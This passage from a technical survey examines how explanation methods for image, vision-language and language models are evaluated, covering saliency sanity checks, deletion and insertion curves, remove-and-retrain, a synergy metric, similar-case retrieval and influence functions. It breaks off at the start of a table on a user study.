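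A method can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to its quality. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the choice of task. When an image contains a single handwritten digit on an empty background, a map for an untrained network may well highlight the digit, and so should a correct map for a trained one. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the two photographs for untrained networks but only the espresso for the trained network, so Guided Backpropagation passed this time.

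Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raise two further objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The first is that the usual measure of similarity between maps depends on their covariance, which is about zero for two maps of random static. Such maps count as very different, so a method that explains nothing gets the best possible result. The second is that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can, so a faithful map must leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues ranked methods by how well their scores tracked the effect of blurring parts of the image, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, reversing the ranking from the randomisation test.

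Researchers still use the test, but with less confidence. Sarpong and Commey call it necessary but not sufficient. *Hidden Monotonicity*, a paper on image classifiers from January 2026, treats it only as a complementary check. For one method in that paper, the maps from before and after randomising the last three layers had a rank correlation of about 1.00. *READ* (2026), which explains video models, randomises all the weights, which removes the objection about intact lower layers but not the one about noise. If a map stays the same after full randomisation, on a task where the correct map should change, it does not explain what the model learned, but a map that changes may still be wrong.

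### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, argued that human judges cannot tell whether a map shows the true cause of a decision, and proposed deletion and insertion as automatic measures instead. Let $f(I, T)$ be the model's probability for its original answer, given image $I$ and question $T$. Let $I_k$ be the share $k$ of the image that the map ranks highest, and $I_\varnothing$ a blank or blurred image. Then

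$$\text{Del} = \int_0^1 f(I\setminus I_k,\, T)\,dk, \qquad \text{Ins} = \int_0^1 f(I_\varnothing\cup I_k,\, T)\,dk$$

A good map gives a small area under the deletion curve and a large one under the insertion curve. Many papers subtract the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score.

Both measures use only the order in which a map ranks the regions. A map that gives the heart 0.90 and a hospital tag 0.10 gets the same score as one that gives them 0.51 and 0.49, although a doctor would read the two maps differently.

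The results also depend on the details of the test. Yuan and colleagues remove image patches in order of the absolute size of their scores, largest first, so a patch that counts strongly against the answer is removed early, which can raise the answer's probability. *READ* reports results both for replacing removed regions with an average colour and for dropping them from the model's input. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that sharp maps tend to do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion, where extra context helps the model recognise an object in an otherwise black image.

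The same trade-off appears in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, a 2026 comparison of 11 methods by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues. On ViT-Base, a Vision Transformer, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score (0.525). But its deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.138, about twice the 0.068 of a variant of Integrated Gradients. Reporting only one of the two measures could therefore make either method look better, depending on which was reported.

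### Images the model never trained on

Deletion, like occlusion, can lower the model's confidence because the altered picture is strange and not because evidence is missing. Halfway through the test, for example, grey squares cover half the chest in an X-ray. Suppose the probability of "yes" drops from 0.9 to 0.3 when a grey square covers the heart. If the same square over an empty corner lowers it from 0.9 to 0.4, most of the drop has little to do with the heart.

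Blurring part of an image makes it look less unnatural than blacking that part out, but may leave evidence behind. Ky and colleagues use a heavy blur with a radius of 30 pixels, because plain black patches can make a vision-language model behave erratically. This blur probably hides a small nodule, but an enlarged heart several hundred pixels wide would still be recognisable, and the diagnosis depends on its width.

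In August 2026, the company Guide Labs proposed making this problem part of the definition of faithfulness. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) sets two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the scores to predict, within a tolerance $\xi$, how much a change to the input will change the output.

$$|\Delta \ell - \widehat{\Delta \ell}| \le \xi$$

Here $\Delta\ell$ is the observed change in the output score and $\widehat{\Delta\ell}$ is the change that the attribution implies. The second condition, validity, requires that the model has trained on inputs altered in this way, or that its training explicitly prepared it for them. Occlusion and SHAP typically fail this condition. Gradients typically fail the first, because they describe tiny changes while people care about large ones.

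Their own model, Steerling-8B, meets the validity condition for hidden words by design. It is a text model with 8 billion parameters that learned by filling in words replaced with a mask symbol, with anywhere from none to all of the text masked. A masked word is therefore an ordinary input for it. Madsen and colleagues report average benchmark results within about 10% of comparable open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The company has an obvious interest in concluding that models need special training to be explainable, but the argument about masking does not depend on that conclusion. Adebayo, who led the 2018 work on randomisation, is the paper's last author.

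Hiding patches is not a valid change in this sense for most of the vision-language models in the tests above, but developers could make it valid by hiding random patches during training. One study of chest X-rays stays close to the training data in another way, by editing a finding out of the image so that the result still looks like an X-ray. Making the change valid doesn't by itself solve occlusion's problem with duplicate evidence.

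### Retraining after removal

A different response to the problem is to train a new network on the damaged images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced this test as ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image by the method under test.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share with an uninformative value.
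3. Train a new network on the altered images, five times for each setting.
4. Measure how far accuracy falls.

Because the retrained network has learned from images with pixels removed, a fall in accuracy means that the missing pixels carried information. In a test on artificial data, researchers knew which features were informative and removed them last. Accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and only informative ones remained to be removed. Attribution methods can do poorly on real photographs. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that networks retrained on small photographs kept their original accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone, when the pixels were selected using Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation or a variant of SHAP.

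*GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR measures a series of new networks and so reveals more about the dataset than about the particular model. Suppose a hospital wants to test a map of its own model, which relies on a tag in the corner of the image, and the map faithfully highlights the tag. Once the tag is removed, a new network can learn to use the heart instead, so accuracy barely falls and the faithful map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge more generally that if several features are fully redundant, accuracy may not drop until all of them are removed.

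The scores also depend on how blurry a map is. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed finished maps with operations that used neither the model nor the data, so they could not add information about the model. The operations often improved the ROAR score anyway, and blurrier masks tended to do better on all three image collections tested. This is probably because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a new network can fill in scattered holes but not one large one.

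The retraining test takes too much computation to use on vision-language models. Comparing eight methods at ten levels of removal, with five repeats each, would take 400 training runs.

### Overlap with what people mark

If a person has drawn a box or an outline around the object, it is easy to check how well a map matches it. The usual measure is intersection over union, which is the area the map and the outline share, divided by the total area they cover. *Rethinking Explainer Trust* (Somani and Prasad, 2025) tested nine methods this way on one photo classifier. On a standard collection of everyday photographs, Grad-CAM reached 0.70, Integrated Gradients 0.55 and LIME 0.46.

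Overlap scores measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. If a classifier recognises an aeroplane by its wings, a faithful map covers the wings and misses most of the outline. Somani and Prasad also describe bird classifiers that rely on the perch or the foliage, and a faithful map of one of these would barely overlap the bird. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports that larger vision models did not consistently increase overlap on test images that included chest X-rays.

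In the same experiments, the overlap between the Grad-CAM and LIME maps of the same everyday photograph was often below 0.4. When two maps differ this much, at least one must be a poor guide to the regions the model relied on, unless they show different effects, as Shapley values and Integrated Gradients do in the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$. Somani and Prasad suggest treating agreement between methods as a sign of stability, not truth. That seems right, since methods that share a weakness will make the same mistake.

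### Planted ground truth

Researchers can build images for which they know the correct map, rather than having to guess it. The espresso-and-baboon task is one example, and planting a spurious cue during training is another. Zimmermann and Boussard (2025), in *Needle in a Patched Haystack*, did this for models that read pages as images.

They were mainly interested in ColPali, which searches document pages. ColPali turns each word of a query and each patch of a page into a vector. For every query vector $q_i$ it finds the best match among the patch vectors $d_j$, and it adds up these best matches to score the page:

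$$\text{score} = \sum_i \max_j\, \langle q_i, d_j\rangle$$

The heat map shows how closely each patch matches one query word, so it is tied more directly to the output than most heat maps are. But each patch vector also contains information from the rest of the page, so a patch can be bright because of something elsewhere on the page.

The researchers divided an image into a grid aligned with the model's patches and placed one special patch in each position in turn. They built four kinds of image: a black patch among white ones, a single word on an empty page, a word among copies of another word, and a word in a page of filler text. A map succeeded if its brightest patch was the special one.

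On the simplest images, ColPali's map never succeeded. The black patch usually ranked high, but at some positions it ranked near the bottom, and a ring-shaped area at the lower left behaved differently from the rest of the page. The researchers traced this ring to the model's image encoder. ColQwen, a similar search model, also had a bias towards the lower left. Accuracy generally improved as the images looked more like real documents, which both models were trained on.

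That improvement limits what the test can show. A white grid with one black square is as unfamiliar to a document model as an X-ray covered in grey squares is to a medical model, so the worst results may not carry over to normal pages. The test also does not check whether the special patch determined the page's score. The third model, the general-purpose Gemma 3 4B, does not directly use the match between vectors to answer questions, so a failure there is a fault of the map and tells us little about the model. The test does establish that similarity maps can have blind spots at fixed positions, which a few attractive examples would not reveal.

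### When the question already gives the answer

Deletion and insertion have a further problem when a model takes both text and images. Suppose a photograph shows a tennis racket in one small patch, and the model answers yes to "Is there a tennis racket?" with a probability of 0.9. A perfect map ranks the racket first, while a random map reaches it halfway through on average. If the answer depends on the racket's pixels, the probability of yes is 0.1 whenever the racket is hidden. But if the wording of the question is enough to produce the answer, the probability stays at 0.9 throughout with either map.

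| Model | Perfect map: deletion | Perfect map: insertion | Random map: deletion | Random map: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs to see the racket | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Can answer from the question | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Both measures can separate the perfect map from the random one in the first row, but not in the second. Ky and colleagues work out the extreme case, in which the model is completely certain with or without the image. Every map, whether perfect or random, then has a deletion score of 1, the worst possible, and an insertion score of 1, the best possible.

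In real examples that used a human-drawn box around the racket as the perfect explanation, the deletion curve stayed nearly flat. But the box is a faithful explanation only if the model used the racket. If the model ignored the photograph and answered from the question, the flat curve is correct, and a map that highlights the racket is plausible but not faithful. The box deserves credit despite the flat curve only if the image and the text would each have been enough to produce the answer. Image deletion cannot distinguish that case from one in which the model ignored the photograph.

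Ky and colleagues ranked eight explanation methods and a random control twice, once by removing and restoring image patches and once by doing the same with the words of the question. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was −0.06 overall, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. It was 0.22 on one dataset of yes/no questions and 0.50 on a harder one, but with only nine entries to rank, neither value was statistically significant. For one model on one dataset, attention rollout scored second best on images and worst on words.

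The paper calls this an "evaluation collapse", but the result can be read more mildly, because ranking patches and ranking words are different tasks and a method may be good at one and bad at the other. Flat curves also give all methods the same score, which makes the ranking less clear but doesn't reverse it. Still, the result shows that a good score on images is no reason to trust a method's scores for words.

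Captions depend more on the image than answers to questions do, so they largely avoid the problem. Using image deletion and insertion, *Saliency-R1* (2026) found clear differences between methods on captions by Qwen2.5-VL-3B. For the same model's answers to questions, Ky and colleagues measured combined image scores between −0.005 and 0.008 for every method, indistinguishable from random.

### Measuring the interaction

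The alternative that Ky and colleagues propose measures how much image and text contribute together beyond what each contributes alone. For one patch and one word, with everything else hidden, the interaction is

$$\Delta = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{patch}) - f(\text{word}) + f(\text{neither})$$

If the model needs both to answer, this is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$. If the word alone decides the answer, it is $1 - 0 - 1 + 0 = 0$. If either one is enough, it is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$. The Shapley interaction index averages this quantity over all selections of the other patches and words. Computing that average takes far too many runs for a real model.

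The new metric, synergistic faithfulness, instead computes the interaction along the deletion and insertion curves. With $T_k$ for the highest-ranked share of the words and $T_\varnothing$ for a fully masked question,

$$\text{syn}_\text{ins}(k) = f(I_\varnothing\cup I_k, T_\varnothing\cup T_k) - f(I_\varnothing\cup I_k, T_\varnothing) - f(I_\varnothing, T_\varnothing\cup T_k) + f(I_\varnothing, T_\varnothing)$$

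$$\text{syn}_\text{del}(k) = f(I\setminus I_k, T\setminus T_k) - f(I\setminus I_k, T) - f(I, T\setminus T_k) + f(I, T)$$

The final score is the average of the areas under the two curves. Computing it with ten steps takes 62 runs of the model and about 11 seconds. In a check on 200 examples, the score had a rank correlation of 0.92 with an exact interaction index. The researchers computed that index for a simplified version of the problem, with all patches and words merged into eight groups, which took 281 seconds per example. The check shows that the score approximates the interaction, but not that a high interaction means a faithful explanation.

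A simple example for the formulas is a model whose answer depends on one patch and one word. A perfect explanation ranks both first. A random explanation includes both by step $k$ with probability $k^2$, and the area under $k^2$ is one third.

| How the model answers | Perfect explanation | Random explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both patch and word | 1 | ⅓ |
| Uses only the word | 0 | 0 |
| Either one is enough | −1 | −⅓ |

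The metric works well in the first row. In the last row, the case Ky and colleagues use to criticise deletion and insertion, the random explanation scores better. The metric is therefore useful only where most questions require both image and text, though the researchers did choose datasets that other teams had designed to limit answers from text alone.

### What the synergy benchmark found

The benchmark covers three open models: LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-VL (3 billion) and an InternVL model (2 billion). Its three datasets are RePOPE, which has yes/no questions about whether an object is present, and CVBench and MMStar, which have multiple-choice questions.

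| Method | CVBench | MMStar | RePOPE | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.095 | 0.102 |
| Attention rollout | 0.103 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.101 |
| Rollout with gradients | 0.110 | 0.137 | 0.081 | 0.099 |
| Input times gradient | 0.092 | 0.112 | 0.083 | 0.090 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.084 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.089 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.075 | 0.103 | 0.083 | 0.084 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.074 | 0.102 | 0.079 | 0.081 |
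| TAM | 0.082 | 0.114 | 0.070 | 0.081 |
| Random | 0.069 | 0.096 | 0.068 | 0.073 |

The three methods that follow attention through the network perform best. LLaVA-CAM and TAM, both designed for vision-language models, barely beat random scores. With thousands of examples, these differences are statistically significant, but they are small, since random scores achieve 72% of the best method's result. The choice of model affects the result more than the choice of method. On MMStar, random scores reach 0.172 with InternVL, while AttnLRP reaches only 0.079 with Qwen.

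The benchmark is the wrong test for methods that are only meant to locate objects, such as showing a user where the model sees a racket. TAM shows which part of an image activates a particular word, but in the benchmark that word was usually "yes", "no" or a letter such as "B", which doesn't name anything in the picture. The metric also requires a ranking of the words in the question, so a method with a good image map and a poor word ranking gets a low score. Ky and colleagues left out EAGLE and IGOS++ because those methods score only images.

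This test is reasonable for a user who wants to know why the model answered yes, and the poor results of TAM and LLaVA-CAM are a warning. In some of the published examples, the two methods even failed to locate what the question was about. A model correctly answered that a picture contained one scarf, but the methods highlighted a bright red mat and a person's torso. For a question about a person at the edge of a boat in another picture, both methods highlighted the cattle in the middle.

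Implementation also affects the ranking. The researchers approximated Integrated Gradients with only five steps, far fewer than its inventors recommend. They also had to omit a rule that AttnLRP's developers recommend for image encoders, because it caused numerical errors. AttnLRP still ranked first, although its image maps looked diffuse.

### Averages and rare inputs

No method performs best in every setting. Kowsar and colleagues tested their 11 methods on photographs and ten collections of medical images, using six measures and three image models. SmoothGrad ranked first overall on ResNet-50, an older classifier, but close to last on ViT-Base. Occlusion ranked first on the image half of CLIP, which has the same architecture as ViT-Base but was trained on captions instead of labels. A hospital therefore cannot rely on a published ranking to choose a method without testing it on its own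 model and images.

Even a test on its own images would mostly reflect the common ones, because all these scores are averages over a test set. Suppose a benchmark contains 10,000 X-rays, ten of which show a rare heart defect, and a method's score falls from 1 to 0 on all ten. Its average drops by 0.001, the gap between first and second place in the synergy benchmark. Scores vary much more than that between individual cases. AttnLRP's scores had a standard deviation of 0.13, more than four times its average lead over random scores.

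The way researchers select test images makes the problem worse. Kowsar and colleagues scored explanations only for images that the model had classified correctly, though they acknowledge that wrong predictions matter clinically. They also dropped both collections of chest X-rays. They dropped one because a few classes were far more common than the rest, as happens when some diseases are rare, and this made the models' predictions useless.

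Scoring rare cases separately would help, but it takes a lot of data. A hospital needs about 96 examples of a rare finding to estimate how often a map fails on it, to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence. If one X-ray in 2,000 shows the finding, the hospital would have to collect about 192,000 X-rays. It can still run deletion and insertion on a single rare X-ray. But a rare image with grey squares on it is even further from the training data than an ordinary image with grey squares, so a fall in the model's confidence is harder to interpret in the cases where the doctor most needs to understand it.

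## Explanation by similar cases and training examples

An explanation by example leaves the image intact, so it avoids the problems caused by covering parts of the image with grey squares. But the cases most similar to the image in the model's internal representation can be very different from the training examples that most influenced its answer. Suppose 10,000 training X-rays show almost the same ordinary heart. Each may closely match a new patient's X-ray, but deleting any one would hardly change the model, because 9,999 near-copies would remain.

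### Similar cases

To find cases similar to a new image, software runs every image in a collection through the model once and stores the vector each image produces at a chosen layer. It then computes the new image's vector at that layer and returns the $k$ images with the closest vectors, called its nearest neighbours. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

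An image's nearest neighbours are the images that the network encodes most similarly at one layer. Later layers may separate them, so the model can give different answers for two close neighbours. *CheXtriev* (2026), a retrieval system for chest X-rays, uses occlusion to explain a match. It hides one anatomical region of the retrieved X-ray at a time and draws a heat map of how much the similarity changes. If hiding the heart lowers the similarity most, the heart contributes most to the match, but a diagnosis of the same X-ray may depend on something else.

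Prototypes are a small, fixed set of representative cases, such as three typical enlarged hearts. Some networks compare every input with learned prototypes and compute their answer from the similarities, so the comparison is part of the model. In other systems, software picks the prototypes after training. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) points out that pathologists already compare ambiguous cases with familiar ones, but that a model's results depend on the quality of its internal vectors. A prototype represents what is typical, so a rare condition has none unless developers reserve one for it.

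### Why rare cases get poor matches

A rare input has few stored cases around it, so the search has to reach further. Let $n$ be the number of stored cases, $d$ the number of dimensions, and $\rho$ the share of cases per unit of volume near the new input. A ball of radius $r$ has a volume of $c_d r^d$, where $c_d$ is a constant, and contains about $n\rho c_d r^d$ cases. Setting this number to $k$ gives the distance to the $k$-th neighbour:

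$$r_k \approx \left(\frac{k}{n\rho c_d}\right)^{1/d} \propto \rho^{-1/d}$$

If examples are a thousand times sparser around an input, its nearest neighbours are 10 times farther away in 3 dimensions, about twice as far in 10, and only 1.4% farther in 512. Real images vary in far fewer independent directions than their vectors have numbers, so the actual increase is larger than 1.4%. Even so, distance can be a weak warning of a poor match. Most viewers never see this warning, because the search returns $k$ neighbours for every input and nothing marks them as poor matches unless the software shows their distances, ideally next to those for ordinary inputs.

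The number of relevant cases in an archive also limits what a search can find. If the archive contains two cases of a disease, at least three of the five nearest neighbours must show something else. Rare findings are even harder to detect with methods that pool many neighbours. *DS@GT ARC at ImageCLEFmedical 2026* (2026) describes a system that labels medical images using vectors from BiomedCLIP, a model that matches such images with text. Its best version took the 50 nearest training images and kept a label only if the neighbours with that label supplied at least 35% of the maximum possible similarity. When all 50 are about equally similar, at least 18 must have the label. A finding with ten training images would almost never appear in the output, however well those ten matched.

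Roesel, Kiermeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Pathology foundation models for training-free case retrieval in salivary gland tumors*, tested retrieval on rare diseases. For each of the 137 tumours in their archive, which covered 12 types, they searched the others for similar cases. They compared four image-only models. With the best one, Atlas2, the nearest case was the same type as the query tumour 62.5% of the time, and at least one of the five nearest was the same type 81.3% of the time.

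Three of the types had only two cases each, so each case had one correct match in the archive. All four models ranked that match first for both melanomas and both carcinoid tumours, but none did so for the basal cell adenocarcinomas. This is encouraging but rests on only six tumours. The averages weight every type equally, so the two melanomas and two carcinoids account for 16.7 of Atlas2's 62.5 points. The researchers also left out types with a single case, which have no correct match. A hospital faces the same situation whenever a patient has a disease missing from its archive.

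The similarity scores would give only limited help in such a case. Among the five nearest neighbours, a correct match outscored an incorrect one about 75% of the time with Atlas2 and 65% with the smallest model in its family, where chance is 50%. The smallest model also produced the highest scores on average, so a high score is hard to interpret without knowing the model's usual range.

### Which training examples changed the answer

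The direct way to measure a training example's effect is to delete it, retrain the model and compare the new model's answers with the original's. Influence functions, a statistical technique that Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017, estimate the difference without retraining.

Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss, or error, of a model with parameters $\theta$ on example $z$. Training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss $R$ over $n$ examples. If one example gets a little extra weight $\varepsilon$, the parameters shift by $\Delta\theta$ to a new minimum, where the gradient is again zero:

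$$\nabla R(\hat\theta+\Delta\theta) + \varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta+\Delta\theta) = 0$$

The gradient of $R$ was already zero at $\hat\theta$. For a small shift, the equation therefore becomes $H\Delta\theta + \varepsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta) \approx 0$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $R$. Solving for the shift gives $\Delta\theta \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. Deleting the example corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/n$, so the loss on a test input changes by about

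$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_\text{test},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The training gradient on the right gives the direction in which the example moves the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts this direction into a parameter shift, which is larger where the loss is flatter. The test gradient converts that shift into a change in the test loss. If the result is positive, the example was helpful, because deleting it would increase the test loss.

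The formula can fail for exactly the examples that matter most to a rare input. Suppose a weight $w$ affects the output only for one rare heart defect, and a single training X-ray shows that defect. The correct output is $y$ and the loss is $\tfrac12(y-w)^2$. Training also applies weight decay, a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2$ that keeps parameters small. The trained weight is then $w = y/(1+n\lambda)$. Without the X-ray it would be zero, so deletion changes it by $-w$. The influence function instead predicts

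$$\Delta w \approx -w\,\frac{n\lambda}{1+n\lambda}$$

With $n\lambda = 0.1$, the estimate is only 9% of the true change. As the penalty approaches zero, the model fits the X-ray perfectly, its gradient vanishes, and the only example of the defect gets a score of zero. Large networks also fit many of their training examples almost perfectly, so the same could happen with them.

### Approximations for large models

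The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 2 billion parameters, it has $4\times10^{18}$ entries and is too large to store, let alone invert.

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, does without the Hessian. One training step on example $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla L(z,\theta)$ and so lowers the test loss by about $\eta$ times the product of the two gradients. TracIn adds up this product over checkpoints saved during training:

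$$\text{TracIn}(z,z_\text{test}) = \sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z_\text{test},\theta_t)$$

Some applications use only the gradients of the finished model, as *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) does for a language tutor. Two examples then count as related if training on each would move the parameters in the same direction.

TRAK (2023) uses a random projection to compress each gradient into a much shorter vector, which roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. It treats the model as linear in these compressed gradients, so the curvature correction takes little computation, and it averages the scores over several trained models. The more recent TrackStar also compresses gradients and corrects for the correlations among them.

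Kronecker-factored methods, known as K-FAC, keep more of the Hessian's structure. For each linear layer they approximate the block of second derivatives by combining two small matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs $u$ and one from the gradients $\delta$ at its outputs:

$$H_\text{layer} \approx \mathbb{E}[uu^\top]\otimes\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top]$$

A layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs has 4.2 million weights, so the full block would have about $1.8\times10^{13}$ entries, while the two factors together have 8.4 million. EK-FAC refines this method by using gradients from individual examples to correct the scale of each direction. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models in earlier work of this kind were vision transformers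 with 300 million parameters.

### Comparing the estimates with retraining

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, checked influence estimates by retraining image classifiers and other small networks without individual training examples. In a network small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, the rank correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening a network's layers from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

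Correlations were lower for larger networks. For the handwritten-digit test image with the highest loss, the correlation was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for ResNet-50. When Basu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images they tried.

That last result is partly due to the comparison. Removing one photograph out of 1.2 million has a tiny effect, and training is noisy. When the researchers trained the ImageNet model a little longer on all the data, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68, which could hide the effect of any single deletion. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, examined the validation procedures because the cause of the fragility was still unclear.

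Deleting many examples at once makes the effect easier to measure. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses one such test, the linear datamodeling score, with 100 versions of the language model GPT-2, each trained on a different half of the data. The test adds up the influence scores of each version's training examples and checks whether the totals rank the versions in the same order as their actual losses. A good score supports the estimates for large groups of examples, but it doesn't establish that the estimates are accurate for each of the five images a viewer might be looking at.

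The meaning of the scores is also uncertain, because a deep network has no unique minimum and so the derivation above does not strictly apply. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore interprets influence as how the trained model would respond if an example were given more weight, not as a prediction of retraining without it. The ranking can also change with the test image, because every score contains the test gradient. For a simple network, *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) found that small changes to the input disturb the scores more as the number of input dimensions grows.

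### Tests on language models

Rarity was a direct part of the test in Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*. The researchers fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter language models on 20 harmful examples mixed with varying numbers of harmless ones. When a model then complied with a harmful request, they checked whether each method ranked a harmful training example first. The results for Llama 2 were:

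| Harmful share of training data | Gradient product | LiSSA | DataInf | Similar internal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| 25% | 29.2% | 40.8% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| 8% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |

LiSSA and DataInf are approximations that include the Hessian. In the last row, picking an example at random would have been right 8% of the time, so all three influence methods did worse than chance. With the other model, Mistral, they were right between 10% and 21% of the time, compared with 96% for similar vectors.

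The harmful examples clearly mattered as a group, since fine-tuning on harmless examples alone left the models safe. But the test favours similarity, because one harmful request resembles another whether or not it influenced the answer. Li and colleagues therefore also retrained models on the examples each method had selected. Those chosen by similarity gave better results on two of three tasks and about the same on the third. Similarity also worked less well when harmful examples were rare. When they made up 8% of the data, only 51% of the examples in a longer top-ranked list were harmful for Llama 2, and only 16% for Mistral.

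One cause they identify is damping, a constant $\lambda$ that software adds to the Hessian's diagonal to make it invertible. In a model with very many parameters, the Hessian is close to zero in most directions, so $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$ is close to $I/\lambda$. The curvature correction then has almost no effect, and the method reduces to a product of gradients. Another cause is that the formula estimates influence from changes in parameters, which may not match changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on only harmful examples moved its parameters as far as fine-tuning it on only harmless ones, but the first model complied with 91% of harmful requests and the second with under 1%.

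In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in November. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, removed every sentence with a chosen property, such as reflexives like "himself", and trained again. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so they knew the removed sentences mattered. Then they counted how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences had the property.

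The result was up to 86% for one construction ("there are few cars"), 30% for reflexives, and at most 35% for facts. Plain keyword search found the reflexives every time, though it did worse than the best influence method on most other properties. K-FAC was the most consistent of the three methods compared. The researchers ranked sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version of a test sentence than an incorrect one. A user who doesn't know the right answer can't make that comparison.

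Many of the apparent misses were still relevant. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" plausibly helps a model with "the boy hurt himself". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19% mentioned both. So an influential example can contain only part of the evidence, and a person might not recognise it as the source of the answer.

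### From image patches to training examples

An influence score normally treats a training image as a single unit. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, introduced a method in October that also identifies the patches and words through which a training example has its effect. MOSAIC, as they call it, works in four steps:

1. Insert a sparse autoencoder into a middle-to-late layer of the vision-language model. This small network rewrites the vector at each position using at most 128 of 8,192 features. Its training favours features that cover one coherent image region and match the words for it.
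2. Shortlist training examples whose gradients resemble the test input's gradient.
3. Estimate the influence of each shortlisted example with EK-FAC.
4. Divide that influence among the features and positions of the training example.

Let $r_{tj}$ be the strength of feature $j$ at position $t$ in the training example, and let $P$ be the product of test gradient, inverse curvature and training gradient. The share of that feature at that position is

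$$A_{tj} = -r_{tj}\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial r_{tj}}$$

The scores at image positions form a heat map over the training image. For a finding of an enlarged heart, the user could see a training X-ray, the patches its influence came from, and the matching words.

Yao and colleagues tested MOSAIC on Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma-4-E2B, two open models with about 2 billion parameters, after fine-tuning them for captions, chest X-rays and questions about photographs. On chest X-rays, a typical feature covered 9% of the image patches in Qwen and 18% in Gemma, compared with 58% and 96% with an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Removing the 256 most influential features from Gemma changed 38.3% of its answers to questions about photographs, while removing the 256 most active changed 8.3%. Keeping only the 64 most influential features preserved 75.0% of the answers, compared with 48.3% for the 64 most active.

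These experiments test the features, not the training examples. Confirming that the listed examples changed an answer would require retraining the model without them, and the researchers leave stronger checks of this kind to future work. One result suggests caution about the example rankings. When the researchers removed the image from the test input, examples that had ranked high tended to rank low, with correlations of −0.80 to −0.56 between the new and original rankings. The feature rankings stayed fairly similar, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.80. The reversal could reflect how the models use images or how the rankings were estimated.

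The team's search for a curvature method gives another reason to check results against retraining. With the raw Hessian, running the solver for 10 steps and for 160 steps produced top-ten lists with no example in common. Another estimate gave almost identical rankings on different samples of data (a correlation of 0.993), but it left the test gradient nearly unchanged and so amounted to a plain gradient comparison, much as Li and colleagues had argued about damping.

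The chest X-ray models were also weak. They chose correctly between "absent", "uncertain" and "present" only 43% and 45% of the time, so their influential examples provide little evidence about what a competent model learns from.

### Do the examples help people?

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared similar cases with heat maps in a study of 320 lay users. Each user saw a photograph with a label and a confidence score from ResNet-34, an older image classifier, and decided whether the label was correct. Most groups also saw an explanation. The similar-cases group saw the three nearest training images from the model's predicted class. The table gives average accuracy.

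| Explanation shown | ImageNet photographs | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
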